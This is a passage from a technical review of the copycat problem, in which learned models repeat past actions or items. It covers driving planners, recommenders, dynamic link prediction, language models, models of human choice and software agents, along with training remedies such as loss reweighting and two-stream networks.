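The first test used 2,406 NAVSIM samples in which the human driver turned by at least 30 degrees within four seconds. A plan counted as a success if it turned at least half as far in the same direction and avoided collisions, wrong-way driving, red lights and leaving the road. The four models succeeded on 86% to 95% of these samples. In closed loop, they passed only 9% to 68% of the turns, depending on the model and simulator, even though the closed-loop rule was more lenient and allowed running a red light. Replays of the human drives passed 88%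 to 100%.

NAVSIM's turn samples are easy for several reasons. In about half of them the car is already turning, and 99% to 100% of the plans continue the turn. The command, which comes from the recorded future, gives the right direction in 97% of the samples. Even at the start of a turn, driving straight ahead rarely takes the car off the road within four seconds. In one example the driver turned 50 degrees to the right. A plan that made the turn scored 0.98, and one that went almost straight scored 0.95.

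Gao and colleagues trace many of the closed-loop failures to small errors in heading. Copying could also produce this pattern, since a planner that merely continued its current motion would pass the samples that begin in mid-turn and fail to start turning in closed loop. But the four models also planned a turn in 92% to 97% of the samples in which the car had not yet begun to turn, which copying does not explain.

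On HUGSIM they started each turn from eight slightly different positions, headings or speeds. Most models passed 23% to 41% of the turns from some starts and failed them from others. The successful and failed runs were hard to tell apart until the car entered the junction, where the heading in the failed runs drifted away. Gao and colleagues then intervened in two ways:

- They rotated the car by 4 degrees at the junction entrance in turns that a model normally passed. Depending on the model, a rotation toward one side made 3 of 17, 5 of 27 or 14 of 44 turns fail. Moving the car sideways by 5 centimeters caused only 1 failure in 176 runs.
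- In turns that had failed, they rotated each plan to correct the car's heading error, typically by one or two degrees. This rescued 36 of 71 turns. Rotations of the same size in a random direction rescued 3.

The planners in these runs started to turn, but their own driving put them slightly off course and they corrected too weakly. This is closer to covariate shift than to repeating the previous action, so a low score on turns is not in itself evidence of copying. It doesn't explain every failure, though, because one model, WA-JEPA, did not take 42% of the AlpaSim turns at all, as a copier might. The interventions changed the car's position, its heading or the finished plan, but not the motion inputs, so they don't show whether such a model was following its own past motion.

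A training experiment also fits the covariate shift explanation. Gao and colleagues started from an open-source lane-keeping model that passed 19% of the AlpaSim turns. Further training on recordings raised the pass rate to 51%, and a stage of DAgger in the simulator raised it to 76%. Without samples from the model's own driving, the pass rate fell by 9 to 15 points on each of the three simulators. More training on cars that the experimenters had pushed off their line taught the model to recover from such pushes but didn't improve the turns it drove by itself.

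Averages over whole closed-loop runs can also hide differences in turning ability. WA-JEPA and another model, garage, both scored 0.46 on HUGSIM, but WA-JEPA passed 68% of the turns and garage 51%. Failed turns account for only about a tenth of the lost score. Most HUGSIM scenarios add scripted vehicles, some of which steer into the car. A replay of the human drive, which can't react to these vehicles, scored 0.88 without them and 0.15 with them.

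### The same past with a new destination

Another kind of benchmark keeps the car's past fixed and changes what it should do next. In *Exposing the Copycat Problem of Imitation-based Planner*, Zhou, Shi and Li (2025) took 3,888 scenarios from the Waymo Open Dataset, a collection of recorded traffic. They kept the first second of each and searched the lane map for other destinations at the same distance. For example, if the driver went straight, the new task might be to turn left. This produced about 9,100 scenarios. A planner that only extrapolates the car's past motion should reach the original destination much more often than the new ones.

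An imitation planner tested in closed loop reached the destination in 51% of the original scenarios and 21% of the enlarged set. If the enlarged set includes the original scenarios, as Zhou and colleagues' description suggests, the planner may have succeeded in hardly any of the added ones. Succeeding in 51% of the 3,888 original scenarios and none of the added ones would give a success rate of 22% on the enlarged set.

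However, this planner never receives the destination. It predicts six possible paths from the recent traffic and the map, and follows the most probable one. Even a planner that responded perfectly to the road would fail without the destination. Zhou and colleagues recognize that this comparison is unfair, and also let the planner follow whichever of its six paths ended closest to the destination. It then succeeded in 31% of the enlarged set. That still tests only whether one of the six paths happens to suit the new destination.

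A second planner combined the imitation planner's features with reinforcement learning and, unlike the imitation planner, received the destination. It succeeded in 50% of the enlarged set, compared with 31% for the imitation planner, but it crashed more often (22% against 16%) and left the road more often (27% against 9%). The imitation planner's most common failure was getting stuck, which happened in 45% of its runs and 1% of the second planner's. Because the planners differ in both training and inputs, the gap in success can't be attributed to copying alone. A cleaner test would use an imitation planner that had learned to follow a destination.

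### Changing the scene in words

In *CausalDriveBench*, Chembu, Rao and colleagues (2026) use text to describe a change to the scene. They tested 13 models that process images and language, ten of which were built for driving. The benchmark also uses nuScenes and has 7,285 questions about which objects affect the car. For example, at a junction, a green light affects the car now, a pedestrian beside the crosswalk would affect it if they stepped out, and a parked car has no effect. The best model answered 70.6% of the questions correctly, compared with 45.8% for guessing, and four models did worse than guessing.

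In a further 1,000 tests, the models had to plan a path under a changed premise, for example that the light is red. Some failed by staying close to the path they had planned for the original scene, others by swerving wildly or stopping by default. The model with the lowest error in the original scenes, 0.68 m, had an error of 2.90 m when asked what the car should do after a change. Four models had lower errors after the changes than before because they defaulted to short, generic paths, so a low error could also be misleading.

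A model that keeps its original path may be extrapolating the car's motion, or it may have failed to connect the text with its steering. In a small experiment on one scene, Chembu and colleagues replaced the written reasoning of a driving model, Alpamayo 1.5, with reasoning that called for quite different behavior, and the planned path did not change. The reference paths also have limits, since nobody drove them and language models generated them, aided by checks for collisions and road boundaries.

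Across the 13 models, accuracy on the questions was almost uncorrelated with path error in the original scenes (−0.1). With so few models, the 95% interval runs from about −0.6 to 0.5, so a moderate correlation is possible. The differences within individual models are better evidence that a model with low path error doesn't necessarily respond sensibly when the scene changes.

### An obstacle in the car's path

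In *ReactBench-AD*, Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues (2026) inserted a crossing pedestrian, a standing pedestrian or a stationary car into images of real scenes, at a point the car carrying the cameras would reach in 0.5 to 2 seconds. They changed only the pixels of the object and its shadow, and kept the object consistent across cameras and earlier frames. A standard object detector found the objects in 99.3% of the front-camera images, so they were easy to see.

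The planner produces one path for the original scene and one for the same scene with an obstacle added. The evaluator scores both paths as if the obstacle were there, so the difference in scores measures how much the planner benefits from having the obstacle in its input. If 10% of the original paths would happen to miss the obstacle and 12% of the new paths avoid it, the benefit is only two percentage points.

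Four of the six models were trained on NAVSIM data and tested on NAVSIM scenes. Showing these models a crossing pedestrian improved their results by at most 0.9 points, a standing pedestrian by at most 2.1, and a stationary car by at most 5.6. For one of them, AutoVLA, the paths planned with and without the pedestrian visible differed by an average of less than 5 centimeters in 35% of the scenes with a crossing pedestrian. Excluding cases where even hard braking could not have prevented a collision hardly changed the results.

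Alpamayo 1.5 responded much more, improving by up to 35.7 points on scenes like those it was trained on. Even then, 62% of its paths were unsafe. In most scenes with a pedestrian, its written reasoning included the pedestrian and the need to slow down or stop, but the planned path often had too little braking.

The test is open-loop, so it doesn't count a reaction that would have come a moment later. The inserted objects also aren't fully photorealistic. And a weak response to an obstacle doesn't show that the planner was copying, because it may have recognized the obstacle but not learned to brake hard.

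Theodoridis and colleagues compared checkpoints from successive training stages of two models. The table shows the benefit of seeing a stationary car two seconds ahead, at speeds below 20 km/h.

| Model and training stage | NAVSIM score | Benefit of seeing the car |
|---|---|---|
| ReCogDrive, language-model training on driving tasks | 84.1 | 10.4 points |
| ReCogDrive, imitation learning | 86.5 | 4.9 points |
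| ReCogDrive, reinforcement learning | 90.8 | 3.3 points |
| SimWAM, imitation learning | 90.3 | 6.1 points |
| SimWAM, reinforcement learning | 91.9 | 4.1 points |

In both models, the NAVSIM score rose as the response to the scene weakened. Two models are too few to establish a general rule, and the largest drop in ReCogDrive's response coincided with a change in the part of the network that outputs the path.

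The imitation-learning version of ReCogDrive quickly learned to brake for obstacles when fine-tuned. Theodoridis and colleagues fine-tuned only the part that outputs the path, for 276 steps, on ordinary scenes and scenes with inserted objects. Some of the objects stood beside the car's path, so that the model couldn't simply learn to brake whenever an image looked edited. The average benefit of seeing an obstacle rose from 0.5 to 41.4 points, and the model also braked for animals, though none of the objects inserted in training were animals.

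A further test used unaltered real images of a nearly stationary vehicle ahead and edited only the ego status, so that the car appeared to be driving toward that vehicle. Fine-tuning raised the share of planned paths that were safe from 6.8% to 54.2%, but the model's NAVSIM score barely changed, going from 86.2 to 86.0.

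## Repetition in recommendations, networks, text and human choices

A planner that continues the car's current motion repeats what happened a moment ago. In other sequences, the repeated element can be much older, such as a song from last week, a flight route from last month or a name from the previous page. Predicting a repeat is often correct, and it is a shortcut only when the next element is new.

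### Items a shopper has already seen

A recommender uses a user's history to predict the next item they will click on, buy or play. The copy baseline repeats only the last item, but recommendation studies usually count any item already in the history as a repeat.

*Repetition and Exploration in Sequential Recommendation* (Li, Vardasbi and colleagues, 2023) tested six widely cited recommenders on online shopping records from Diginetica (75,739 users) and Yoochoose (about 1.9 million users). Each recommender had to predict a user's last item from the earlier ones, choosing among more than 30,000 items. The last item was new to 70% of the Diginetica users and 62% of the Yoochoose users.

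Even so, most of the correct first recommendations went to users who returned to an earlier item. For five of the recommenders, these users accounted for 72% to 88% of the correct first recommendations on Diginetica and 89% to 95% on Yoochoose. These shares imply that the recommenders were 6 to 30 times as accurate for returning users as for users who moved on to a new item. For the remaining recommender, RepeatNet, the share was 100%, because its first recommendation always came from the user's history.

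RepeatNet had the best overall accuracy in most comparisons on Diginetica. It beat SASRec, a transformer, by a statistically significant margin, even though SASRec was more accurate for the majority of users, who wanted new items. Li and colleagues therefore recommend testing significance separately for each group of users.

Part of the gap in accuracy exists because repeats are easier to predict. *A Task-Centric Perspective on Recommendation Systems* (2025) points out that a user's history contains far fewer items than the whole catalog. If someone has viewed five items and will return to one of them, a random choice among the five is right 20% of the time, compared with 0.003% if the person will move on to one of 35,000 other items and the choice is made among those.

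But the recommenders also poorly distinguished users who wanted something new from those who didn't. On Yoochoose, SASRec's first recommendation was a new item for 13.4% of the users who wanted one and for 8.5% of those who didn't. That first recommendation could therefore be right for at most 13.4% of the users who wanted a new item.

To test whether repeats in the training data caused this, Li and colleagues removed every user whose next item was a repeat and retrained the recommenders. All of them then recommended new items more often, so the repeats had contributed to the problem. Some still recommended old items, although an old item was never the right answer in the new data. Deleting each user's past items from the recommendations therefore made the first recommendation correct more often for all five recommenders in the table. The table omits RepeatNet because it did not have this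 problem after retraining.

| Recommender | Diginetica | Diginetica, past items deleted | Yoochoose | Yoochoose, past items deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SRGNN | 1.07% | 1.35% | 7.16% | 8.23% |
| GRU4Rec | 0.91% | 1.06% | 6.14% | 7.25% |
| Caser | 0.53% | 0.72% | 4.15% | 5.95% |
| SASRec | 1.19% | 3.00% | 3.30% | 10.35% |
| BERT4Rec | 1.40% | 2.59% | 2.70% | 11.02% |

On Yoochoose, SASRec and BERT4Rec had the lowest accuracy before the deletion and the highest after it. They ranked new items best, but this didn't show before the deletion because old items were at the top of their lists.

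The recommenders repeat items partly because of their design. They represent the user's taste and every item as lists of numbers, and rank items by how well these match. Most use the same numbers to process the history and to score the candidates, so the user's taste comes out similar to the items already in the history, and those items score highly. When Li and colleagues gave SASRec a separate set of numbers for scoring, its accuracy on Yoochoose rose from 3.30% to 8.24% without any deletion. A cloned driving policy, by contrast, learns to copy from persistent data.

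Deleting past items from the recommendations wouldn't work in an ordinary shop, because it would make every recommendation wrong for the 30% to 38% of users who return to an earlier item. Repetition also matters to sellers, because about a third of the 500 items that users most often chose next were SASRec's top recommendation only for users who had already seen them.

More recent studies still find this imbalance. In *TSRec* (2025), every recommender did better on repeats than on new items. On two datasets with repeat ratios of 35% and 17%, methods designed around repeat purchases did worse overall than general ones because they neglected new items.

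In music, listeners often want to hear the same tracks again, so the aim is to repeat the right amount. *Beyond the past* (2025) measures this by comparing the share of repeated tracks in a recommended listening session with the share in the user's real session. If eight of ten recommended tracks are repeats but six of ten real ones are, the recommender repeats too much by 20 percentage points. The difference can be zero even when the recommender repeats the wrong tracks, so the study also reports accuracy separately for repeated and new tracks.

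### Links that recur in a network

Airlines fly the same routes every day, and people email the same colleagues. These flights and emails are links in a network that changes over time, and the task is to predict whether two airports or two people will be linked at a given moment. The records contain only links that occurred, so evaluators add an equal number of negative examples, which are pairs with no link at that moment.

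*Towards Better Evaluation for Dynamic Link Prediction* (Poursafaei, Huang and colleagues, 2022) introduces EdgeBank, a baseline that stores every past link and predicts a link for any stored pair. Another version stores only links from a recent period. Neither version is trained.

The usual score is AUROC, the probability that a model ranks a random real link above a random negative example, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5. Let *S* be the share of real links that are in EdgeBank's store, and *F* the share of negative examples that are in it. Since EdgeBank gives every pair one of only two scores, its AUROC is:

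$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{S + (1 - F)}{2}$$

Evaluators used to choose negative examples at random. Most pairs in a large network never link, so *F* is close to zero. If *S* is 0.6, EdgeBank scores about 0.8. If the evaluator instead draws all the negative examples from past links that are currently absent, *F* is 1 for the version that stores every past link, and its score falls to 0.3, although it still correctly predicts 60% of the real links.

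*New Perspectives on the Evaluation of Link Prediction Algorithms for Dynamic Graphs* (2023) reports approximately these scores for one dataset. EdgeBank, which relies purely on memory, scored 0.803 with one kind of negative example and 0.303 when the negative examples were past links. TGN, a neural network, scored 0.663 and 0.790 on the same tests, so it beat EdgeBank only on the second.

Poursafaei and colleagues argue that past links make more realistic negative examples. Predicting that a regular commuter flight will be cancelled is more useful than predicting that nobody will fly from the North Pole to the South Pole this week. Past links often recur, so predicting when they won't is harder and more valuable.

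They tested five neural networks and both versions of EdgeBank on 13 datasets. The table shows results for two of the networks on four datasets. Each cell gives the AUROC with random negative examples, then with past links as negative examples.

| Dataset | CAWN | TGN | EdgeBank, all links | EdgeBank, recent links |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LastFM (users playing songs) | 0.97, 0.40 | 0.73, 0.77 | 0.84, 0.50 | 0.84, 0.76 |
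| Contact (students near each other) | 0.96, 0.71 | 0.99, 0.69 | 0.87, 0.54 | 0.93, 0.84 |
| Wikipedia (editors changing pages) | 0.99, 0.84 | 0.98, 0.84 | 0.91, 0.49 | 0.87, 0.77 |
| UN Trade (countries trading food) | 0.96, 0.60 | 0.68, 0.61 | 0.62, 0.54 | 0.67, 0.81 |

CAWN was the best method overall with random negative examples. With past links as negative examples, it did worse than guessing on LastFM, so it tended to rank songs the user had played before above the song they were actually playing. The version of EdgeBank that stores recent links matched or beat every neural network on five of the 13 datasets.

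The networks whose results most resembled those of the all-links EdgeBank were also the ones whose performance fell the most when the negative examples became harder. This suggests that they relied on memorized links, though five networks are too few to be sure.

The rise from 0.67 to 0.81 on UN Trade is odd, because pairs that have never traded should be the easiest negative examples for EdgeBank. Both tests use the same real links, so by the formula *F* must have been 28 points higher with random negative examples. Poursafaei and colleagues warn that in dense networks such as this one, a random negative example may be a real link. They added a check to prevent this, but any real links it missed would lower the score with random examples.

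*Base3* (2025) reports that EdgeBank was still a widely used and competitive baseline in June 2025. EdgeBank remembers which pairs have linked before, so it cannot predict a link between a new pair. PopTrack, another simple baseline, can sometimes predict new pairs because it predicts links to whatever is currently popular. Evaluators who report both baselines can tell whether a model does better than remembering pairs and predicting popular destinations.

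### Repeating a word and looking one up

In text, repeating the last word is almost never the right prediction, but words from earlier in a document often return. Kim (2026), in *Which State Should Prediction Read?*, grouped about 2 million tokens of web text by how far back the same token had last occurred. For 57% of them, the same token had occurred earlier in the document.

Kim used these groups to compare two language model designs and reported the difference in loss as both a number and a percentage. Dividing the number by the percentage gives the approximate loss for each group, shown in the last column. A loss of 3.9 means the model typically gives the correct token a probability of about 2%, and a loss of 1.3 means about 27%.

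| Last occurrence of the token | Share of tokens | Approximate loss |
|---|---|---|
| None, the token is new to the document | 42.8% | 3.9 |
| 1–16 tokens back | 13.9% | 1.3 |
| 17–64 tokens back | 21.0% | 1.4 |
| 65–256 tokens back | 14.5% | 2.0 |
| 257–1,024 tokens back | 6.6% | 2.7 |
| More than 1,024 tokens back | 1.2% | 3.3 |

The copy baseline could be right for at most 13.9% of these tokens, and probably for far fewer, since that figure counts repeats from up to 16 tokens back. New tokens make up 43% of the text but over 60% of total loss. An average over text is therefore much more sensitive to new elements than an average over driving data, where almost every step is a repeat.

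A model can have low loss on recent tokens without looking them up, because words such as "the" recur every few tokens and it can predict many of them from grammar alone. So Kim also examined a narrower group, tokens that complete a pair first seen more than 64 tokens earlier. For example, if a document mentions Marie Curie and the word "Marie" appears again much later, a model can find the earlier "Marie" and predict "Curie".

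Transformers copy from earlier text using attention heads, components that move information between positions in the text. A previous-token head records at each position which token came just before it. An induction head then searches these records for the current token and copies the token at the matching position. When Kim disabled the three strongest previous-token heads in each of four models, the loss on tokens that complete a repeat of an earlier pair rose by 0.095 to 0.202, roughly two to three times the rise for all tokens. Disabling other heads raised the loss on the same tokens by at most 0.020.

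This kind of copying depends on the current input, because the model retrieves "Curie" only when the current word is "Marie". The prediction would still be wrong if the text were now referring to Marie Antoinette.

The stronger of the two designs was better at more than copying. It reduced the loss by about 1% to 2% at every distance, and about 60% of its advantage came from tokens that were new to the document.

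Copying can predict repeated text correctly and still be a poor model of how people read it. Vaidya, Turek and Huth (2023), in *Humans and language models diverge when predicting repeating text*, showed 100 people passages of 40 to 100 words from spoken stories, repeating each passage up to three times. They saw one word at a time and occasionally guessed the next one. GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, predicted the same words.

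For one passage, the correlation between GPT-2's accuracy and people's on each word was 0.87 on the first reading, 0.24 on the second and 0.05 on the third. People improved a little with each repetition, but GPT-2 was nearly perfect from the second reading on. Some of the fall in correlation is unavoidable, because GPT-2's accuracy hardly varies once it gets almost every word right, but the gap in accuracy is still large.

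Vaidya and colleagues traced GPT-2's recall to induction heads, which first appear in the sixth of its 12 layers. They made the heads in that layer favor recent words, roughly as human memory does. This brought the model's accuracy on repeated passages closer to people's, including on passages the researchers hadn't used for the adjustment, but it made the model's predictions on other text worse.

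### People who repeat their own choices

People who choose repeatedly between the same options tend to stay with their last choice, even when the rewards give them little reason to. A model of human choice should therefore predict repetition, but a model that predicts little else can also score well.

The best-known recent model of this kind is Centaur, which Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Centaur*. They fine-tuned the language model Llama 3.1 70B on written records of psychology experiments to predict a participant's next choice from the instructions and the session so far. Their paper appeared in *Nature* in 2025. Pirolli (2025), in *Not Even Wrong*, notes that the data included over 10 million choices by about 60,000 people in 160 experiments, and that Centaur outperformed every model designed for one particular task.

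When Centaur predicts a recorded choice, its input includes the participant's real earlier choices, so this is an open-loop test. The two-step task, a common experiment on habit and planning, illustrates how much habit alone could explain. A participant first picks one of two options, each of which usually leads to its own second stage but sometimes leads to the other option's. A choice at the second stage may bring a reward. Someone acting out of habit repeats any first choice that ended in a reward, while someone who plans will switch if the reward came after an unusual transition, because the other option is more likely to lead back to the stage where the reward was.

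*Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) reports that Centaur's average loss in predicting people's choices in this task is 0.51. Assigning equal probability to two options gives a loss of 0.69. A rule that always assigns a 79% probability to repeating the last choice would also reach 0.51 if participants did so 79% of the time. We can't tell how much Centaur improves on this rule without knowing how often participants repeated their choices.

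Binz and colleagues also tested Centaur on this task in closed loop. Its choices covered much the same range as people's, from pure habit to planning. This is stronger evidence than the loss, because Centaur could not continue a participant's habits. But it doesn't show that Centaur plans as people do, and *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* notes that the model has no explicit mechanism for evaluating the first choice by planning.

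Pirolli objects more broadly that Centaur is a model of behavior without cognition, because a theory of cognition should explain the processes that produce a choice. The 2024 preprint presented Centaur as the first true unified model of human cognition, but the *Nature* version makes this claim less strongly.

A swap test could more directly separate the effect of habit on a model's predictions from the effect of the task. The experimenter could change only the instructions, for example by asking for the option that pays least. A model that still predicted the same choices would be continuing the participant's habits.

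### Software agents that repeat their own actions

Language models that operate software choose their next action partly from a record of their previous actions. *AppSim-Bench* (Feng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 such agents on 557 tasks, such as sending a message or buying a product, in simulated phone apps. The best agent, which used Claude Opus 4.7, completed 50.3% of the tasks, though stronger models have appeared since.

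Each agent could take at most 50 steps. Of the 10,583 runs, 2,036 reached this limit, and only 0.44% of those succeeded. In 83% of the runs that reached the limit, the agent performed the same action at least three times in a row, and in 66% at least five times. The best agent reached the limit in only 33 runs, but 27 of these also contained three identical actions in a row.

Feng and colleagues caution that repeating an action can be valid if the screen changes between repeats, as when an agent scrolls down a long list. They also counted repeats only in runs that reached the limit, so it isn't clear how much more common repetition was in failed runs than in successful ones. In *The Cognitive Bandwidth Bottleneck*, Xu, Zheng and colleagues (2025) call an action repetitive only if it is redundant and does not advance the task, which excludes useful scrolling.

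Repetition may also result from failure rather than cause it. Feng and colleagues set the agents to give their most probable output at every step. If an agent taps a button that doesn't work, the screen stays the same, so an agent that looked only at the screen would choose the same tap again without copying anything from its record.

Wan, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Conversational Inertia in Multi-Turn Agents*, tested whether the record of past steps itself makes agents perform worse. They used some randomness in choosing actions, partly to reduce such loops. Three older or smaller models performed eight kinds of task, including mazes, web shopping and games, with either the full record or only the last six steps.

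| Model | Average score with the full record | Average score with the last six steps |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 54.4 | 64.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48.3 | 58.6 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 64.6 | 66.0 |

All three models did worse on average with the full record, even though it contains more information. The largest drop was in the maze, where Qwen3-8B scored 39 with the full record and 74 with the last six steps. The longer record helped on some tasks. GPT-4o-mini scored 62.0 on simulated household tasks with the full record and 52.5 without it.

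Wan and colleagues attribute the drop to imitation. As the record grew, the models paid more attention to their own earlier responses, while their attention to information from the environment stayed about the same. Each token in a new response also attended strongly to tokens at about the same position in earlier responses, as one would expect if the model used them as a template. But attention alone doesn't prove that the earlier responses determined the action, and long inputs can worsen a model's performance in other ways.

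*From Inertia to Objectivity* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) varied only the way it presented search results to models. It used 245 web searches with clearly irrelevant results, so the right next step was to search again. In one condition, the conversation showed the model making the search, and in the other, the model received the same results as reference material. Most of the models, which dated from 2024 and 2025, rejected the irrelevant results about 15% to 30% more often when they received them as reference material.

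This is close to a swap test. However, another model had written the search queries in advance, so most of the models were reacting to queries that were only presented as their own. The two conditions also place the results in different parts of the conversation, which could account for some of the difference.

Here, copying means staying on the same path, because opening a page from the search results is a new action. Staying is often correct, but in another 209 searches at least one result was worth opening.

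## Training changes that aim to prevent copying

The agents that Wan and colleagues tested did better on average when they saw only the last six steps of their record. Hiding part of the past was also one of the earliest remedies for copying in driving research. Researchers have since changed the training loss, how information flows through the network, or the features the network computes. Any of these changes may stop a policy from relying on the previous action, but the policy may also recover that action from another input or lose history that the task needs.

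### Hiding past motion and withholding the speed

In 2018, Bansal and colleagues hid the trail of the car's past positions in half of ChauffeurNet's training examples, where the network had to predict the driver's path from the road and the traffic. The method requires past motion to be a separate input, so that hiding it removes nothing else. Even then, a network can achieve a low loss by extending the trail when it is visible and using the road only when it isn't. Lee's drone policy behaved in much the same way. After training with state dropout, it still followed the last command on expert frames.

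When the history consists of images, dropping it also removes the motion information the policy needs. Wen and colleagues tested this in 2021 on HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, with two successive images as input. A clone given both images got a reward of 615, and a clone given only the current image got 4. Randomly dropping the earlier image during training reduced the reward from 615 to 96. In the CARLA driving simulator, random dropping made almost no difference.

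A more drastic step is to withhold the policy's readings of its own state altogether. Lu and colleagues' robot arms usually did better without readings of their own position and grip. Wen and colleagues withheld the car's speed in a comparable test in CARLA, and performance fell. A policy with one image completed 9.2% of its routes in dense traffic, down from 42.7%, and a policy with six earlier images completed 25.7%, down from 33.0%. The results may differ because a single image often shows an arm's position but doesn't show a car's speed.

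Withholding the speed did not stop the copying either. Wen and colleagues predicted each policy's next action from its earlier ones, as they had in 2020. The error was 1.60 × 10⁻² for the expert, 0.97 × 10⁻² for the clone with a history and a speed reading, and 0.74 × 10⁻² for the clone with a history but no speed reading. The clone was therefore more predictable without the speed reading, as would be expected if it inferred its past motion from the images instead.

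### More weight where past actions predict badly

Wen and colleagues change the loss rather than the inputs. They argue that training favors copying whenever copying has a lower average error on the recordings than the policy that drives best. Suppose a recording has 1,000 frames, and the driver's action changes in 10 of them. A copier has an error of 1 at each change and 0 elsewhere, for a total of 10. A policy that drives well but imitates imperfectly might have an error of 0.2 at each change and 0.02 in every other frame, for a total of 21.8. Ordinary training therefore favors the copier. If errors at the changes count five times as much, the totals become 50 and 29.8, and training favors the good driver. In this example, any weight above about 2.5 has the same effect.

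To find the frames that deserve more weight, Wen and colleagues first train a small network $\psi$ that sees only the expert's past actions. Its squared error at step *t* is:

$$e_t = \big(\psi(a_{t-1}, a_{t-2}, \dots) - a_t\big)^2$$

A large error means that the action changed in a way the past did not predict. The weight of each frame is then either a step function of this error or a smooth one:

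$$w_t = \begin{cases} W & \text{if } e_t \text{ is among the largest errors} \\ 1 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases} \qquad \text{or} \qquad w_t = \frac{\exp(\tau e_t)}{\sum_j \exp(\tau e_j)}$$

The sum runs over the frames in one training batch, and $\tau$ controls how steeply the weight rises with the error. The policy then trains on the weighted squared error. Computing the weights took less than 15 minutes even on the largest dataset.

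In CARLA with the speed reading, weighting with the step function raised the success rate of the clone with a history from 33.0% to 43.4%. This only made up for the harm from adding the history, since a policy with one image and the speed reached 42.7%. The result is more convincing without the speed reading, where the policy needs the history. The weighted policy completed 36.8% of its routes, compared with 25.7% for ordinary cloning with a history and 9.2% with one image, so it made better use of the history. It was also less predictable from its past actions, with a prediction error of 1.31 × 10⁻², though still more predictable than the expert.

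The method assumes that an unpredicted action is a response to something the policy can observe. But a slip of the driver's foot is also hard to predict, and Wen and colleagues warn that their weights would emphasize such noise. Results also depend on how steep the weights are. Some policies trained with a very large *W* could not keep to their lane, because ordinary frames counted for too little. On HalfCheetah, the smooth function raised the reward from 615 to 819, but the step function lowered it to 470 (standard deviation 205).

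### Repeated actions and rare actions in games

*Game-TARS* (2025), from ByteDance, introduces an agent that plays many games with keyboard and mouse, and uses a simpler weight. More than 90% of the actions in its training recordings repeat the one before. The first step of a new action has a weight of 1, and every further repeat halves the weight:

$$w_t = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{k_t - 1}$$

Here $k_t$ is the number of consecutive steps the action has lasted, including the current one. A key held for 20 frames has a total weight of about 2 instead of 20, and the first frame accounts for half of it. Unlike deleting idle frames, this weighting keeps examples of waiting in the data, which matters because a player sometimes has to wait. But the weight depends only on how recently the action changed. If a player taps a key in every second frame, every step gets full weight even though past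 actions predict it perfectly.

The table compares two versions of the agent. The first two rows come from more than 100,000 recorded steps, and the others from tasks the agents carried out in Minecraft.

| Measure | Ordinary loss | Halved weights |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on all recorded steps | 59% | 47% |
| Accuracy on non-repeating steps | 12% | 39% |
| Success at exploring and handling objects | 44.9% | 46.2% |
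| Success in combat | 14.5% | 22.2% |
| Success in menus, such as crafting | 37.8% | 42.3% |

The gain in combat is substantial, and the menu tasks also took a third fewer steps. The 1.3-point gain in exploring and handling objects may be chance, since the comparison has no error ranges. *Game-TARS* attributes the ordinary model's higher overall accuracy to copying, but copying can't be the whole explanation. If actions repeat as often in the test recordings as in the training data, the copy baseline would score above 90%, so a model that scores 59% must also make many mistakes on repeat steps. The second row is also ambiguous, because the paper defines these steps as ones where the *predicted* action differs from the previous one. Taken literally, this definition makes the figure closer to precision than to accuracy on change steps.

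Giving more weight to rare actions is a different remedy. In *TaskFrame*, Wang, Pu and colleagues (2026) trained a Minecraft agent on about 100 hours of human play, in which only 3.2% of the segments showed combat. They sampled combat segments six times as often as others, building segments three times as often, and segments in which the player used an item 1.5 times as often. But sampling a whole segment more often repeats its held keys as well as its key presses, so the switching rate within the segment stays the same and copying is as accurate there as before.

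The agent killed its target in 51% of combat episodes, against 31% for the best of the other agents tested. Wang and colleagues did not train a version without the extra sampling, so its contribution is unknown. Success ranged by task from 67% with cows to 35% with zombies. The agent mined stone in every episode when stone surrounded it, but in none when it first had to find some. Wang and colleagues attribute that failure to searching, which is rare in the training segments and takes much longer than the one second of history that the agent receives, a limit that reweighting cannot change.

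Wen and colleagues tested rarity-based weights in driving by grouping the expert's actions into categories and giving the less common categories more weight. Success fell from 33.0% to 20.3% when the model received the speed reading, and from 25.7% to 14.7% when it did not. Sharp left turns are rare, but most of their frames continue a turn that has already begun, so a model can still predict those frames by copying the previous action.

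### A separate path for memory

Both kinds of weighting leave the network free to copy and only make copying more costly. Chuang, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Resolving Copycat Problems in Visual Imitation Learning via Residual Action Prediction*, instead restrict how information about the past can reach the action. Their network has two streams:

1. The memory stream receives the current image and the earlier ones. It learns to predict the change in the expert's action, $a_t - a_{t-1}$.
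2. The policy stream receives only the current image and the features $m_t$ from a middle layer of the memory stream. It learns to predict the action $a_t$ itself.

A barrier lets features pass from the memory stream to the policy stream but blocks the training signal from flowing back, so the policy stream's errors can't train the memory stream to pass on the previous action.

The memory stream can take a shortcut too, because predicting zero change is correct whenever the action repeats. But that prediction doesn't help the policy stream much, which doesn't know the previous action. At a red light, the policy stream still has to look at the light to choose between the brake and the accelerator.

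Chuang and colleagues derive this design from a goal in information theory. The features should contain as much information as possible about the current action beyond what the previous action already gives. If $r_t = a_t - a_{t-1}$, then:

$$I(m_t; a_t \mid a_{t-1}) \ge H(r_t \mid a_{t-1}) - H(r_t \mid m_t)$$

The first term on the right depends only on the data, so training can raise the bound by making the change easier to predict from the features. This doesn't ensure that the features omit the previous action. At a green light, the correct change is from brake to throttle if the driver was braking, but zero if the driver was already accelerating, so predicting the change well requires knowing the previous pedal. Chuang and colleagues acknowledge that their objective can't guarantee that information about the previous action is removed. When they trained a small network to recover the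 previous action from the features, its error was 7.50 × 10⁻², compared with 4.83 × 10⁻² using features from ordinary cloning, so their features contained less information about the previous action but probably still some.

They also directly tested how much the policies relied on apparent past motion, using recorded frames where the car was moving and the policy had chosen to keep going. They replaced every earlier image with the current one, which made the car appear to be standing still. Ordinary cloning switched to stopping in 40.9% of these frames, keyframe weighting in 23.0% and the two-stream network in 16.2%. Both remedies reduced this reliance but did not eliminate it.

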